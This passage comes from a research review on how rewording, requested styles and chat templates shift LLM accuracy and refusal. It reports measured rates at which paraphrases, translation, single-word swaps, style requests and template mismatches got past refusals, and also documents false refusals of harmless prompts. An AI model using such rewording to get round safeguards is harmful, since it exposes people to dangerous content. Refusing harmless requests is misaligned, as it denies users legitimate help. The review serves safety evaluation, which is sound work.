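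The experiment did not check whether the questions were in the training data. Each model answered questions reworded by the other 7-billion-parameter model, which sometimes added or dropped information, and the rigid answer format caused some errors. Better paraphrases seem to lower accuracy much less. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase six multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, and the average loss for six open models was between zero and 1.2 points. GPT-4o may have made some questions easier by putting them in more standard language, which would hide any accuracy lost because models had memorised the original wording.

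Faghih and colleagues point out that models often fail on the original wording of a question and succeed on paraphrases. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, 4.4% of questions went from correct to not correct by majority vote, and 3.2% went the other way. On GSM8K, the figures were 1.8% and 1.3%. If models had memorised the original wording, rewording should mainly turn correct answers into wrong ones. The net loss is small, so memorisation cannot explain most of these flips, though it could explain some.

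### Newer and more capable models

Romanou and colleagues also tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The table gives the accuracy lost, in points, under four kinds of change. Each figure is the largest loss among the changes of that kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding with symbols | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
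| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added context includes a persona or an emotional phrase. Padding lowered accuracy much less in the two commercial models than in the open ones, but typos and odd spacing lowered it by at least 6 points in every model. Paraphrasing had very little effect except on GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to reduce computing costs, and it might well have done better with more reasoning.

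Romanou and colleagues measured changes on individual questions by splitting the variance of the right-or-wrong scores into two parts, one from differences in difficulty between questions and the other from changes between versions of the same question. The second part accounted for up to half of a model's total variance. This is an upper limit on the effect of the prompt because they ran each version only once, so the second part also includes run-to-run variation.

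*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found that templates usually influenced the output scores of small models more than the questions did. This may be one reason why layout often matters more than paraphrase.

Template effects also appear in models from 2026. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with a standard few-shot template, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored at least 87% on all five. On one task where about half the correct answers were "yes", GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time. A simpler prompt reduced this to 45.5%. The model could evidently distinguish the cases, as LLaMA-2 could without the colons, but the template biased it towards one answer.

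Larger models are not consistently less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Su and colleagues found that the MMLU spread was 18 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 16 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. On a test of common sense, the larger model had a wider spread than the smaller one (40 points against 29). *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found no significant relationship between size and spread among ten models with 1–8 billion parameters.

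Paraphrase sensitivity falls with capability on some tasks. On GSM8K, paraphrasing changed the outcome on 17.7% of problems for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 4.1% for the largest. Letting the largest model reason at length reduced this to 3.1%. On SimpleQA, the share instead rose from 9.1% for the smallest model to 15.0% for the largest, and to 20.5% when the largest reasoned at length. Many of the SimpleQA changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, because even the largest model got only about 4% of the questions right.

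GPT-4.1 shows the same contrast between tasks without that complication. Switching from the original wording to the majority vote changed whether the answer was correct on 8.8% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 3.1% on GSM8K. GPT-4.1 answered 38% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly and 94% of the GSM8K problems. This fits the margin model, since a capable model is further from making a mistake on easy questions. Comparing refusal with performance on a test set that strong models answer almost entirely correctly, such as GSM8K, will therefore make capability look robust.

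## How much refusal changes when a request is reworded

As with accuracy, rewording hardly changes the average refusal rate but does change the outcome on some individual requests. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* has the most careful measurements. It tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in its canonical wording and four other forms. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests got a safe reply in the canonical wording and an unsafe one in another form. The same kinds of rewording made the models refuse 6–18% of a set of harmless prompts that they had answered before.

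These results could mean that rewording makes models more willing to help with harmful requests, or that it shifts their decisions in both directions, turning some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals. Training models to be more cautious would help in the first case, but in the second it could not reduce unsafe compliance without adding false refusals.

### Harmful requests in five forms

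The 370 requests came from HarmBench and AdvBench and concerned physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent crime. The researchers tested each request in its original English and as an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They fixed every wording in advance and sent identical text to all the models. Some earlier studies had asked the tested model to translate or rephrase a request before answering it, so their results depended on both the model's skill at rewording and its willingness to comply. Fixing the wordings in advance also avoids the selection problem that arises in jailbreak research when only successful rewordings are kept.

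A Claude model classified each reply by whether it was a refusal and, separately, whether it contained useful harmful content. A person labelled 185 of the replies without seeing the model's labels. On harmful content, the person and the model agreed at 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure was 0.92 for English replies and 0.82 for Chinese ones. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to unsafe compliance.

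| Form of request | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 18.9 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| English paraphrase | 13.8 | 14.3 | 13.2 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Chinese | 20.0 | 7.8 | 15.1 | 6.2 | 13.5 |
| Mixed English and Chinese | 19.2 | 6.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Indirect question | 6.8 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| At least one of the five | 25.1 | 27.8 | 20.5 | 12.4 | 16.8 |

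Comparing each reworded form with the original gives 20 tests, six of which were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Unsafe compliance fell in five of the six. The only significant rise was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where 24 requests went from a safe response to an unsafe one and 2 went the other way. Typically only about 26 requests changed outcome in a comparison, so a test could reliably detect a difference only if at least about 78% of those changes were in the same direction.

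Some of the falls in harmful content may not be real gains in safety. When the requests were in Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful content less often, but its refusal rate also fell, from 71.4% to 58.6%, so more of its replies must have neither refused nor given harmful content. The experiment cut off replies at 256 tokens, which may have ended some answers before they reached anything harmful. DeepSeek-V3's improvement on indirect questions looks more genuine, because its refusal rate rose from 77.3% to 85.7%.

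The canonical prompt underestimates unsafe compliance only because five attempts find more failures than one. For DeepSeek-V3 and both Gemini models, the canonical wording produced harmful content more often than the five forms did on average. The canonical rate is therefore a reasonable guide to how a model responds to a typical rewording, but a poor guide to what someone could get by trying all five forms.

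Chance cannot explain the new failures in GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, since repeated runs of the original prompts produced none. The researchers did not repeat the original prompts on the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most new failures. Changes in meaning don't seem to explain much either. When they excluded rewordings that had lost the original intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's any-form failure rate fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%. But the same Claude model judged both intent and harmfulness, so an error in interpreting a request could have affected both judgements.

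The same requests tended to fail in several forms. If the forms had failed independently, the share of requests that failed in at least one form would have been 26–58%, rather than 12–28%. Some of this overlap may arise because machine translation produced three of the four rewordings and may have left similar traces in all three. The fourth, an indirect question written by a language model, added new failures on 4.1% of requests for GPT-4o mini, 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% for DeepSeek-V3. A more varied set of rewordings would probably find more failures.

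These results don't suggest that refusal is unusually sensitive to rewording. When an item counted as failed if the model failed any wording of it, rather than only the original, GPT-4.1's failure rate rose by about 24 points on GSM8K and 18 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 5–13 points for refusal. The accuracy experiment used a different model and more wordings per item, so these figures don't show that refusal is less sensitive to rewording than accuracy is.

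### Harmless requests that become refused

The researchers applied the same rewordings to the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. The table shows new failures in each direction as a percentage of all prompts in each set.

| Model | Harmful requests newly answered unsafely | Harmless prompts newly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4 | 14.0 |
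| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. XSTest's prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones, so many of them probably lie close to the threshold for refusal. Any refusal of a harmless prompt also counts as a failure, whereas a harmful request counts only if the model stops refusing and gives useful harmful content. When only refusal is considered, the GPT models refused some of the five forms but not others for 15–18% of harmful requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 39%. The harmless prompts also have no noise floor, so some of their new refusals could be due to chance.

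In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied false refusals using 2,000 harmless prompts and five paraphrases of each. They call it semantic confusion when a model refuses one wording of a request but accepts a close paraphrase. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals counted as confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

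This difference depends on an indirect measure. For each refused prompt, the method finds the five most similar prompts that the model accepted, which need not be paraphrases of the same request. It scores how much the refused prompt differs from each accepted one in its tokens, the probabilities the model assigns to them and the model's overall uncertainty. A refusal counts as confused if its average score is at least 0.75. Mistral's mean score was 0.737 and Qwen's was 0.670, with standard deviations below 0.04. The cut-off is just above Mistral's mean but far above Qwen's, so a 10% difference in mean scores becomes a hundredfold difference in confusion rates. Better evidence would be a count of how many groups of paraphrases received both refusals and answers.

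The effect of wording on false refusals also depends on the task. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues gave 16 open models three harmless labelling tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference), rating politeness and rating offensiveness. They varied the phrasing and the answer format, and usually asked the model to respond as a person of a given gender, race, religion or disability status. On average, the models refused 1.4% of prompts for inference, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. Changes to the prompt made little or no difference to refusals on inference, but some made a large difference on offensiveness.

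Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the offensiveness prompts that left the form of the answer open. Its average across all three answer formats was 13.2%, and the experiment used the formats about equally often, so it must have refused almost none of the prompts that demanded a bare label. Llama 2 7B refused open prompts less often than its average across formats (60.9% against 76.5%). Demanding a bare label changes more than the wording, since it leaves the model no room to explain a refusal. The scorer also counted any reply beginning with "No," as a refusal, so it may have misclassified some ordinary answers. Overall, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that the prompt affected refusal less than the choice of model, task or persona did.

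### The words that set off a refusal

Some words affect refusal far more than others. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) studied eight open models, including five from the Qwen3.5 family with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers took 130 harmful requests that all the models sometimes answered and added an unrelated word associated with harm to the end of each. Refusal rose by 10–49 points, depending on the model. Qwen3.5-4B refused more often even when it could reliably pick out the unrelated word in a separate chat.

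In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced one word in each prompt with a milder synonym. They chose the word whose removal most reduced an internal signal associated with refusal. The table shows the resulting changes, in percentage points, for prompts that models often refused.

| Qwen3.5 model | Fall in refusal of harmless prompts | Fall in refusal of harmful prompts | Change in harmful replies |
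|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 10.4 | 15.7 | −1.4 |
| 2B | 22.5 | 19.5 | +2.6 |
| 4B | 28.1 | 11.4 | +1.0 |
| 9B | 25.9 | 9.1 | +0.2 |
| 27B | 26.5 | 7.6 | +0.4 |

Replacing an unimportant word in the harmless prompts lowered refusal by only 1–5 points across the eight models. Among Qwen models with at least 2 billion parameters, larger models depended less on a single word when refusing harmful requests, perhaps because they responded more to the rest of the request. Their refusals of harmless prompts did not become less dependent on single words as model size increased. However, the harmless prompts were ones that most of the models refused, and the three largest Qwen models refused about 90% of them before any words were replaced.

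Fewer refusals need not mean much more harm. For the largest model, refusal of harmful prompts fell by 7.6 points, but the share of replies that a guard model classified as harmful rose by only 0.4 points (last column). One reason may be that the new word sometimes softened the request. One language model classified 58% of the edited harmful prompts as still asking for the same thing, and a more lenient one classified 71% that way. Among prompts that both models classified as unchanged in meaning, refusal still fell by 1–10 points for harmful requests and 2–16 points for harmless ones, depending on the model tested, so softened meaning explains part of the effect but probably not all of it.

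An ordinary paraphrase only sometimes replaces the most important word, and it may introduce a new word that makes refusal more likely. This could explain why rewording changes individual outcomes in both directions while leaving average refusal rates much the same.

Safety training can teach a model to refuse in response to harmless parts of its training examples. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and had GPT-4o turn each training request into a harmless one about the same subject. One asked how to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet legally and securely. A version of Llama 3 with its refusals largely removed refused 3.6% of these harmless prompts. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions, it refused 71.4%.

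Xue and colleagues then reworded the harmless prompts to different degrees. Paraphrases that kept all the people, objects and actions lowered the refusal rate only slightly, to 70.6%. Dropping one of these elements lowered it to 64.3%, and dropping them freely lowered it to 45.4%. A Llama 2 model trained with a different method showed the same pattern. Its refusal rate fell from 66.9% to 66.1% when the paraphrases kept every element, and to 31.7% when elements were dropped freely.

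These models had learned to refuse a subject, not just the wording of their training examples, and the subject stays the same when a request is paraphrased. But they had not learned well enough what made the training requests harmful. This is compatible with the finding that single words matter, because the plain paraphrases often kept the most distinctive words, such as "filing cabinet", "office" and "documents". Safety behaviour can therefore be fairly stable under paraphrase and still depend on the wrong features of a request.

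### The kind of output requested

The content of a request can affect refusal more than its phrasing does. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), Heverin took about 65 requests about malware that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused, and reworded each in 25 ways. GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the reworded requests and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. However, GPT-4.1 at least partly answered at least one rewording of 31.8% of the original requests, and GPT-4o did so for 27.7%.

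These failures were spread very unevenly. If every reworded request had been equally and independently likely to get past refusal, at least one rewording would have done so for about 74% of the original requests to GPT-4.1 and 67% of those to GPT-4o. Reworded requests for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, got past refusal 24.0% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 16.0% with GPT-4o. For code that records keystrokes, the rates were 9.3% and 6.7%, and for other malware code they were zero. The style of rewording had little effect.

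The margin model plausibly explains this. A ransom note looks more like ordinary writing than malware code does, so requests for one may lie closer to the threshold for refusal. But the experiment is weak evidence of a general loss of safety. Heverin included only requests that the models had initially refused, so rewording could only reduce refusals, and did not report rerunning the original wording. Some rewordings also asked for less detail or only a conceptual description, which a model may reasonably provide.

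### Other languages

In a 2023 experiment cited by *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, translating AdvBench requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's refusals about 79% of the time. Translation into Chinese had much smaller effects in the 2026 experiment, which may reflect better safety training. It may also be because models are trained on far more text in Chinese than in most other languages.

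Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, measured false refusals in French and German. They gave four small open models 1,000 harmless prompts about five subjects, including violence and crime, with or without an opening statement that the user worked as legal counsel for a national supreme court. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused, averaged over the five subjects.

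| Model | French | German | French, with legal role | German, with legal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 16.4 | 46.4 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4 | 4.4 | 12.6 | 7.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Without the legal role, each model's refusal rates in French and German were within 2 percentage points of each other. With the role, Apertus refused 25.0% of the French prompts but only 3.8% of the German ones. A model can therefore refuse plain prompts at similar rates in two languages but differ between them once context is added. Stating a role adds information, so it is more than a surface change, but it gives no good reason to refuse a harmless request.

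Results varied more on real documents. Kucherenko and colleagues asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. When the prompt stated no role, Llama 3.1 refused 12.5% of the French versions, 18.8% of the English ones and 25.6% of the German ones. The other three models refused fewer than 1.5% in every language, so the variation across languages seems specific to Llama.

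### Erosion or instability

In the experiment with 370 requests, rewording did not raise unsafe compliance on average, and most of the significant changes were towards safety. Some harmless prompts also became refused, which would not be expected if rewording generally eroded safety. This suggests that rewording can shift refusal in either direction. The XSTest results don't show whether the shifts balance, because they count harmless prompts that became refused but leave out those that stopped being refused.

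If refusal is unstable under rewording, it resembles accuracy, which rewording also changes in both directions. The trigger-word results fit this reading too, because the same kind of substitution removed both justified and unjustified refusals. In signal-detection terms, that looks more like a shift in the threshold for refusing than a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

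Some evidence supports the erosion reading. GPT-4o mini clearly became less safe in Chinese, as mismatched generalization would predict if its safety training covered Chinese less well than its general training did. Zhang and colleagues also tested word replacement on contrasting harmful and harmless prompts from XSTest. Refusal fell by 16–31 points for the harmful prompts and by 1–13 points for the harmless ones. The drop may have been smaller for the harmless prompts because fewer of them were refused to begin with, and the method for choosing the word differed slightly between the two groups.

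If rewording a request can change whether a model refuses it, refusals protect less well against deliberate misuse, because a person can keep rewording the request until the model answers. This is true even if rewording leaves the average refusal rate unchanged.

### Current frontier models

The most detailed evidence covers older commercial models and small open ones, while developers report clear progress in their latest systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses unnecessarily less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responds harmlessly to a high proportion of harmful single-turn requests and has one of the lowest false refusal rates of any recent model.

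Models now refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, which suggests that they have become better at telling the two apart, rather than just more or less cautious. This could also make refusal more stable under rewording, if fewer requests now lie near the threshold for refusal. Overall refusal rates cannot confirm this, because gains on some requests could cancel out losses on others.

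Tests of current products may also measure more than the model's own behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt than with no system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes further safeguards that stop the public version from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that, for the earlier Claude Fable 5, separate classifiers detect some requests and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8.

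If rewording a request changes such a product's response, the cause could be the classifier rather than the model. Pinneri and Louizos found that open guard models often changed their verdicts when a reply was paraphrased, so classifiers that screen requests may have a similar weakness. To tell which is responsible, researchers would need to test the same reworded requests with the classifiers on and off.

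## Formatting, requested styles and chat templates

Asking for an answer in an unusual style can make models noticeably more likely to give harmful content, but asking for a simple list has little effect. Changing the chat template affects both refusal and accuracy.

### Requests for a particular style

Many prompts in safety benchmarks combine a harmful subject with a phrase that specifies the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". To measure the effect of these phrases, *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni et al., 2025) tested 36 models on 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks, each in its original form and cut down to its core content. GPT-4o shortened the requests, using only words from the originals. Another model checked that the meaning was unchanged, and the researchers inspected 100 examples by hand.

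The full requests produced more unsafe compliance than the shortened ones in 32 of the 36 models. Mistral's models showed the largest increases, while the Gemma and Llama families showed small increases or decreases. The pattern was much the same when two guard models, instead of GPT-4o, judged the replies.

But besides removing style, the shortening turned full requests into fragments with no clear request, and some fragments lost part of the original intent. In one example given to GPT-4o as a guide, a question about plagiarising without getting caught became a phrase about plagiarism. A model may give less harmful content in reply to a fragment simply because the user has requested less.

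In a smaller experiment, Xiao and colleagues prepared 50 harmful phrases by hand and added a request for one of six styles to each. Asking for a list raised unsafe compliance by an average of 1.5 points across the 36 models. The rise was 3.5 points for code, 5.1 for a legal document, 10.2 for a poem, 13.4 for a news story and 28.7 for Shakespearean English. Asking for a list turns a phrase into a full request, as the other requests do, so its small effect suggests that the larger rises came mostly from the styles themselves.

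A list is the most superficial of these changes, since a poem or news story is a different kind of text from a set of instructions. The experiment also didn't test how the same changes affect accuracy. Models might also make more mistakes on ordinary questions if they had to answer in Shakespearean English.

Xiao and colleagues looked for an explanation in attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when producing the next one. For every model except GPT-4o mini, they compared average attention to style words with average attention to words describing the harmful content. Models that gave relatively more attention to style words tended to show larger rises in unsafe compliance (rank correlation 0.46). This doesn't show that attention caused the rises, and researchers disagree about how well attention weights explain a model's behaviour.

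There was no significant correlation on the unsafe prompts from XSTest. Those prompts are so blatant that models answered only 3% of them unsafely on average, which left little room for differences between models. The margin model would predict this for requests far from the refusal threshold.

### Training on one style

Style phrases may weaken refusal because models have mostly seen them in harmless requests. Some evidence comes from the OLMo models, whose instruction data are public. Style phrases that raised unsafe compliance shared more two-word sequences with those data than phrases that did not raise it.

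Xiao and colleagues tested the idea directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions. Every instruction asked for a list in some versions of the training set and for a poem in others. The model complied with more harmful requests after training on all versions, and the increase was largest for requests in the same style as the training data. Mixing in instructions with no style phrase reduced the effect, and training on varied styles caused the smallest increase overall.

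After training on one way of asking for a list, the model also became more likely to comply with harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The effect was much smaller for harmful requests that shared only the opening word "Create" with the training data.

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues proposed SafeStyle, which adds 50 examples of safe replies to harmful requests, rewritten to match the style of the other training data. The table shows the percentage-point change in unsafe compliance when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 harmless instructions in one style and tested it on harmful requests in that style.

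| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in varied styles | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

SafeStyle only slightly reduced the quality of the model's replies to harmless requests, which a judge compared with GPT-4o's. Training on poems raised the model's win rate by 16.6 points with SafeStyle and 16.8 points without it. Training on legal documents raised it by 16.4 points with SafeStyle and 19.7 points without it.

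Matching the style mattered a great deal for poems and legal documents but hardly at all for lists. It also mattered little on Dolly, a real training set with varied styles. Unsafe compliance rose by 41.6 points after fine-tuning on Dolly alone, but fell by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle. Developers whose data already vary in style would get most of the benefit from including any safety examples.

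Fifty examples were enough, which suggests that the model could still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning but had stopped refusing them in the new style. Another method, which limits changes to the first tokens of each reply, was also effective. For Llama, it kept the rise to 0.6 points or less in every style, though with smaller gains in quality than SafeStyle for five of the six.

### What a chat template does

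A user can ask for a list or a poem, but the software normally chooses the chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, describes how it works:

1. The software stores a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled with a role. The system message contains general instructions, while the user and assistant messages contain the conversation itself.
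2. The template joins the messages into one continuous text, adding special tokens that show who is speaking or where a message ends.
3. For many models, the template then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn.
4. The model continues the text from that point, and the software displays the continuation as the reply.

A chat model works by continuing text, so if the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it. Different models are trained with different markers, even when they share a base model. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse, so capabilities also depend on the template.

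There is still reason to expect refusal to depend on the chat template more than knowledge does. A model gets most of its knowledge from ordinary text, which has no chat markers, but it learns to refuse mainly in post-training, where developers usually put every example in the template. The model has therefore had much less practice at refusing without the markers than at using its knowledge without them.

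The position of the markers may also matter. Models process text from left to right, so information about a request can pass only to the tokens after it. In most templates, fixed tokens sit between the request and the reply. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that, in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, attention shifted from the request towards these tokens when the request was harmful. Whether the models refused also depended more on information held at these tokens than on information held at the request itself.

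*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse, so a model could recognise that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. Researchers have also found that departures from the expected chat template can weaken refusal.

### Accuracy and refusal in the same grid

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured safety and mathematical ability under the same changes of template. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K's mathematics problems using one template, then tested it on GSM8K problems and 400 harmful requests, using the same template or a different one.

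The table covers three of their templates, all of which use the model's normal chat markers. The plain template adds nothing else, the task template adds a standard preamble that presents the request as a task, and the safety template adds an instruction to be safe. Each cell gives accuracy, then unsafe compliance, in percent.

| Template in fine-tuning | Plain in testing | Task in testing | Safety in testing |
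|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.3 / 2.8 | 20.6 / 4.8 | 6.5 / 0.0 |
| Plain | 33.4 / 11.0 | 24.7 / 20.5 | 30.0 / 1.1 |
| Task | 15.6 / 8.1 | 33.1 / 46.4 | 21.8 / 1.0 |
| Safety | 31.6 / 6.8 | 31.0 / 18.9 | 33.5 / 18.1 |

In each column, both figures are highest where the training and test templates match. Fine-tuning therefore improved mathematics and weakened refusal most in the format used in training. Accuracy depended strongly on the template. The model trained with the task template solved 33.1% of problems with that template but only 15.6% with the plain one, worse than before fine-tuning.

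The safety template adds an instruction relevant to refusal, so the fairest comparison is between the plain and task templates. Switching between them still changed unsafe compliance more than accuracy in all four rows. For the model trained with the task template, unsafe compliance changed by 38.3 points and accuracy by 17.5, but for the one trained with the plain template the changes were 9.5 and 8.7. The pattern remains if we convert the rates to positions on a normal curve to allow for their different starting levels.

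This apparent differential brittleness depended heavily on the choice of harmful requests. Lyu and colleagues drew the 400 requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models tended to fail. When they used AdvBench instead, the same switch changed unsafe compliance by at most 4.5 percentage points, and accuracy changed by more points than refusal did in three of the four rows. AdvBench's requests are probably further from the threshold for refusal. The task preamble may also encourage compliance by presenting the request as something to complete.

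Lyu and colleagues recommended fine-tuning without a safety instruction and adding one when the model is in use. This cut unsafe compliance from 18.1% to 1.1% compared with including the instruction at both stages, while accuracy fell from 33.5% to 30.0%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same strategy cut unsafe compliance from 27.0% to 4.5% and changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Adding 2,483 safety examples to the training data reduced unsafe compliance on the 400 requests to between 0 and 3.5%, depending on the templates. But on 100 harmful requests in an unusual form that the examples did not cover, models with matching templates still failed 12–14% of the time, compared with 0–4% before fine-tuning. As with SafeStyle, safety examples worked best on requests that resembled them.

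### Templates in distillation

The template has similar effects in distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three students on harmless instructions, with and without chat markers, then tested all of them with their standard chat templates.

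The first figure in each cell below is a utility score, based on how closely the wording of the student's replies matches reference answers. The second is the percentage of requests the student complied with on SORRY-Bench, a broad set of harmful requests.

| Student | Before distillation | Distilled without markers | Distilled with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 19.8 / 26.7 | 24.8 / 27.4 | 29.0 / 30.9 |
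| Gemma 2, 2B | 22.4 / 16.0 | 23.6 / 19.2 | 30.2 / 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 22.5 / 36.3 | 24.0 / 34.9 | 29.0 / 41.0 |

Distillation with markers gave the largest gains in utility and the largest losses in safety. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that safety is more sensitive to the template than utility is, based partly on experiments that varied the share of training examples with markers. For Gemma, raising the share from half to all added 0.6 to the utility score and 12.4 points to unsafe compliance.

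Those two numbers have no common scale, and similarity to a reference answer is not the same as accuracy. But the results show that utility and unsafe compliance can rise by different proportions. With markers on half the examples, Gemma got about 91% of the utility gain it got with markers on all of them, but only 61% of the increase in unsafe compliance. The pattern was less regular for Llama on HarmBench, where unsafe compliance was 29.8% with no markers, 23.1% with markers on half the examples and 39.8% with markers on all.

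Budathoki and colleagues suggest that training on harmless replies in chat format overwrites a learned link between the markers and refusal. Measurements inside the student models fit this explanation. The researchers found the direction in each model's internal activity that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its similarity to the original direction, where 1 means identical, was 0.97–0.99 after distillation without markers and 0.53–0.75 after distillation with them.

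They attribute the damage mainly to the student's template, but the largest losses appeared when both student and teacher used markers. When only the Gemma student used them, unsafe compliance on SORRY-Bench was 18.3%, slightly below the 19.2% when neither did.

### Whether newer models are steadier

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) seems to show a large improvement between generations of models. It tested 18 models that can read images, using pictures of written instructions, some harmful and some harmless. The prompt asked only for a description of the picture. The researchers then changed the background, angle, font size or language of the text.

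These changes shifted refusal rates by more than 25 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but by less than 5 points on average for the GPT-5 and Gemini families. However, GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70.4% of the unaltered pictures with harmful text, while GPT-5 refused only 2.8%. GPT-5's refusal rate could hardly fall, so its stability may reflect a more permissive policy on describing pictures rather than a better grasp of their meaning. Describing a picture is usually harmless, so the test mainly measures false refusals.

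The newer family was still sensitive to some changes. Translating the text into Chinese cut the share of pictures that GPT-5 nano described without refusing from 86% to 62%.

When the prompts contain only text, differences between developers may matter more than a model's age. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested five models on 36 biology prompts under four framings. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7–86.7 points for the others. Most of the variation came from a framing that explicitly restricted unsafe answers, so some of the less stable models may have been following an instruction to be cautious.

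*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* suggests that safety on translated requests has improved since earlier studies. But across the 36 models Xiao and colleagues tested, from Llama 2 to models from early 2025, the rise in unsafe compliance with style requests did not correlate significantly with release date or model size.

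## Whether honesty survives rewording

Rewording a prompt seldom makes a model stop answering honestly. In the most direct test so far, dishonest answers changed much more easily than honest ones, the opposite of what we would expect if safety behaviours were generally brittle. But the models in that test gave honest answers most of the time, and this alone could explain much of the difference.

### Truthfulness and honesty

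An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it matches what the model takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls a model inaccurate if its belief differs from the ground truth. A model lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief and is meant to be believed. People dispute whether language models have beliefs, so the paper defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a different one.

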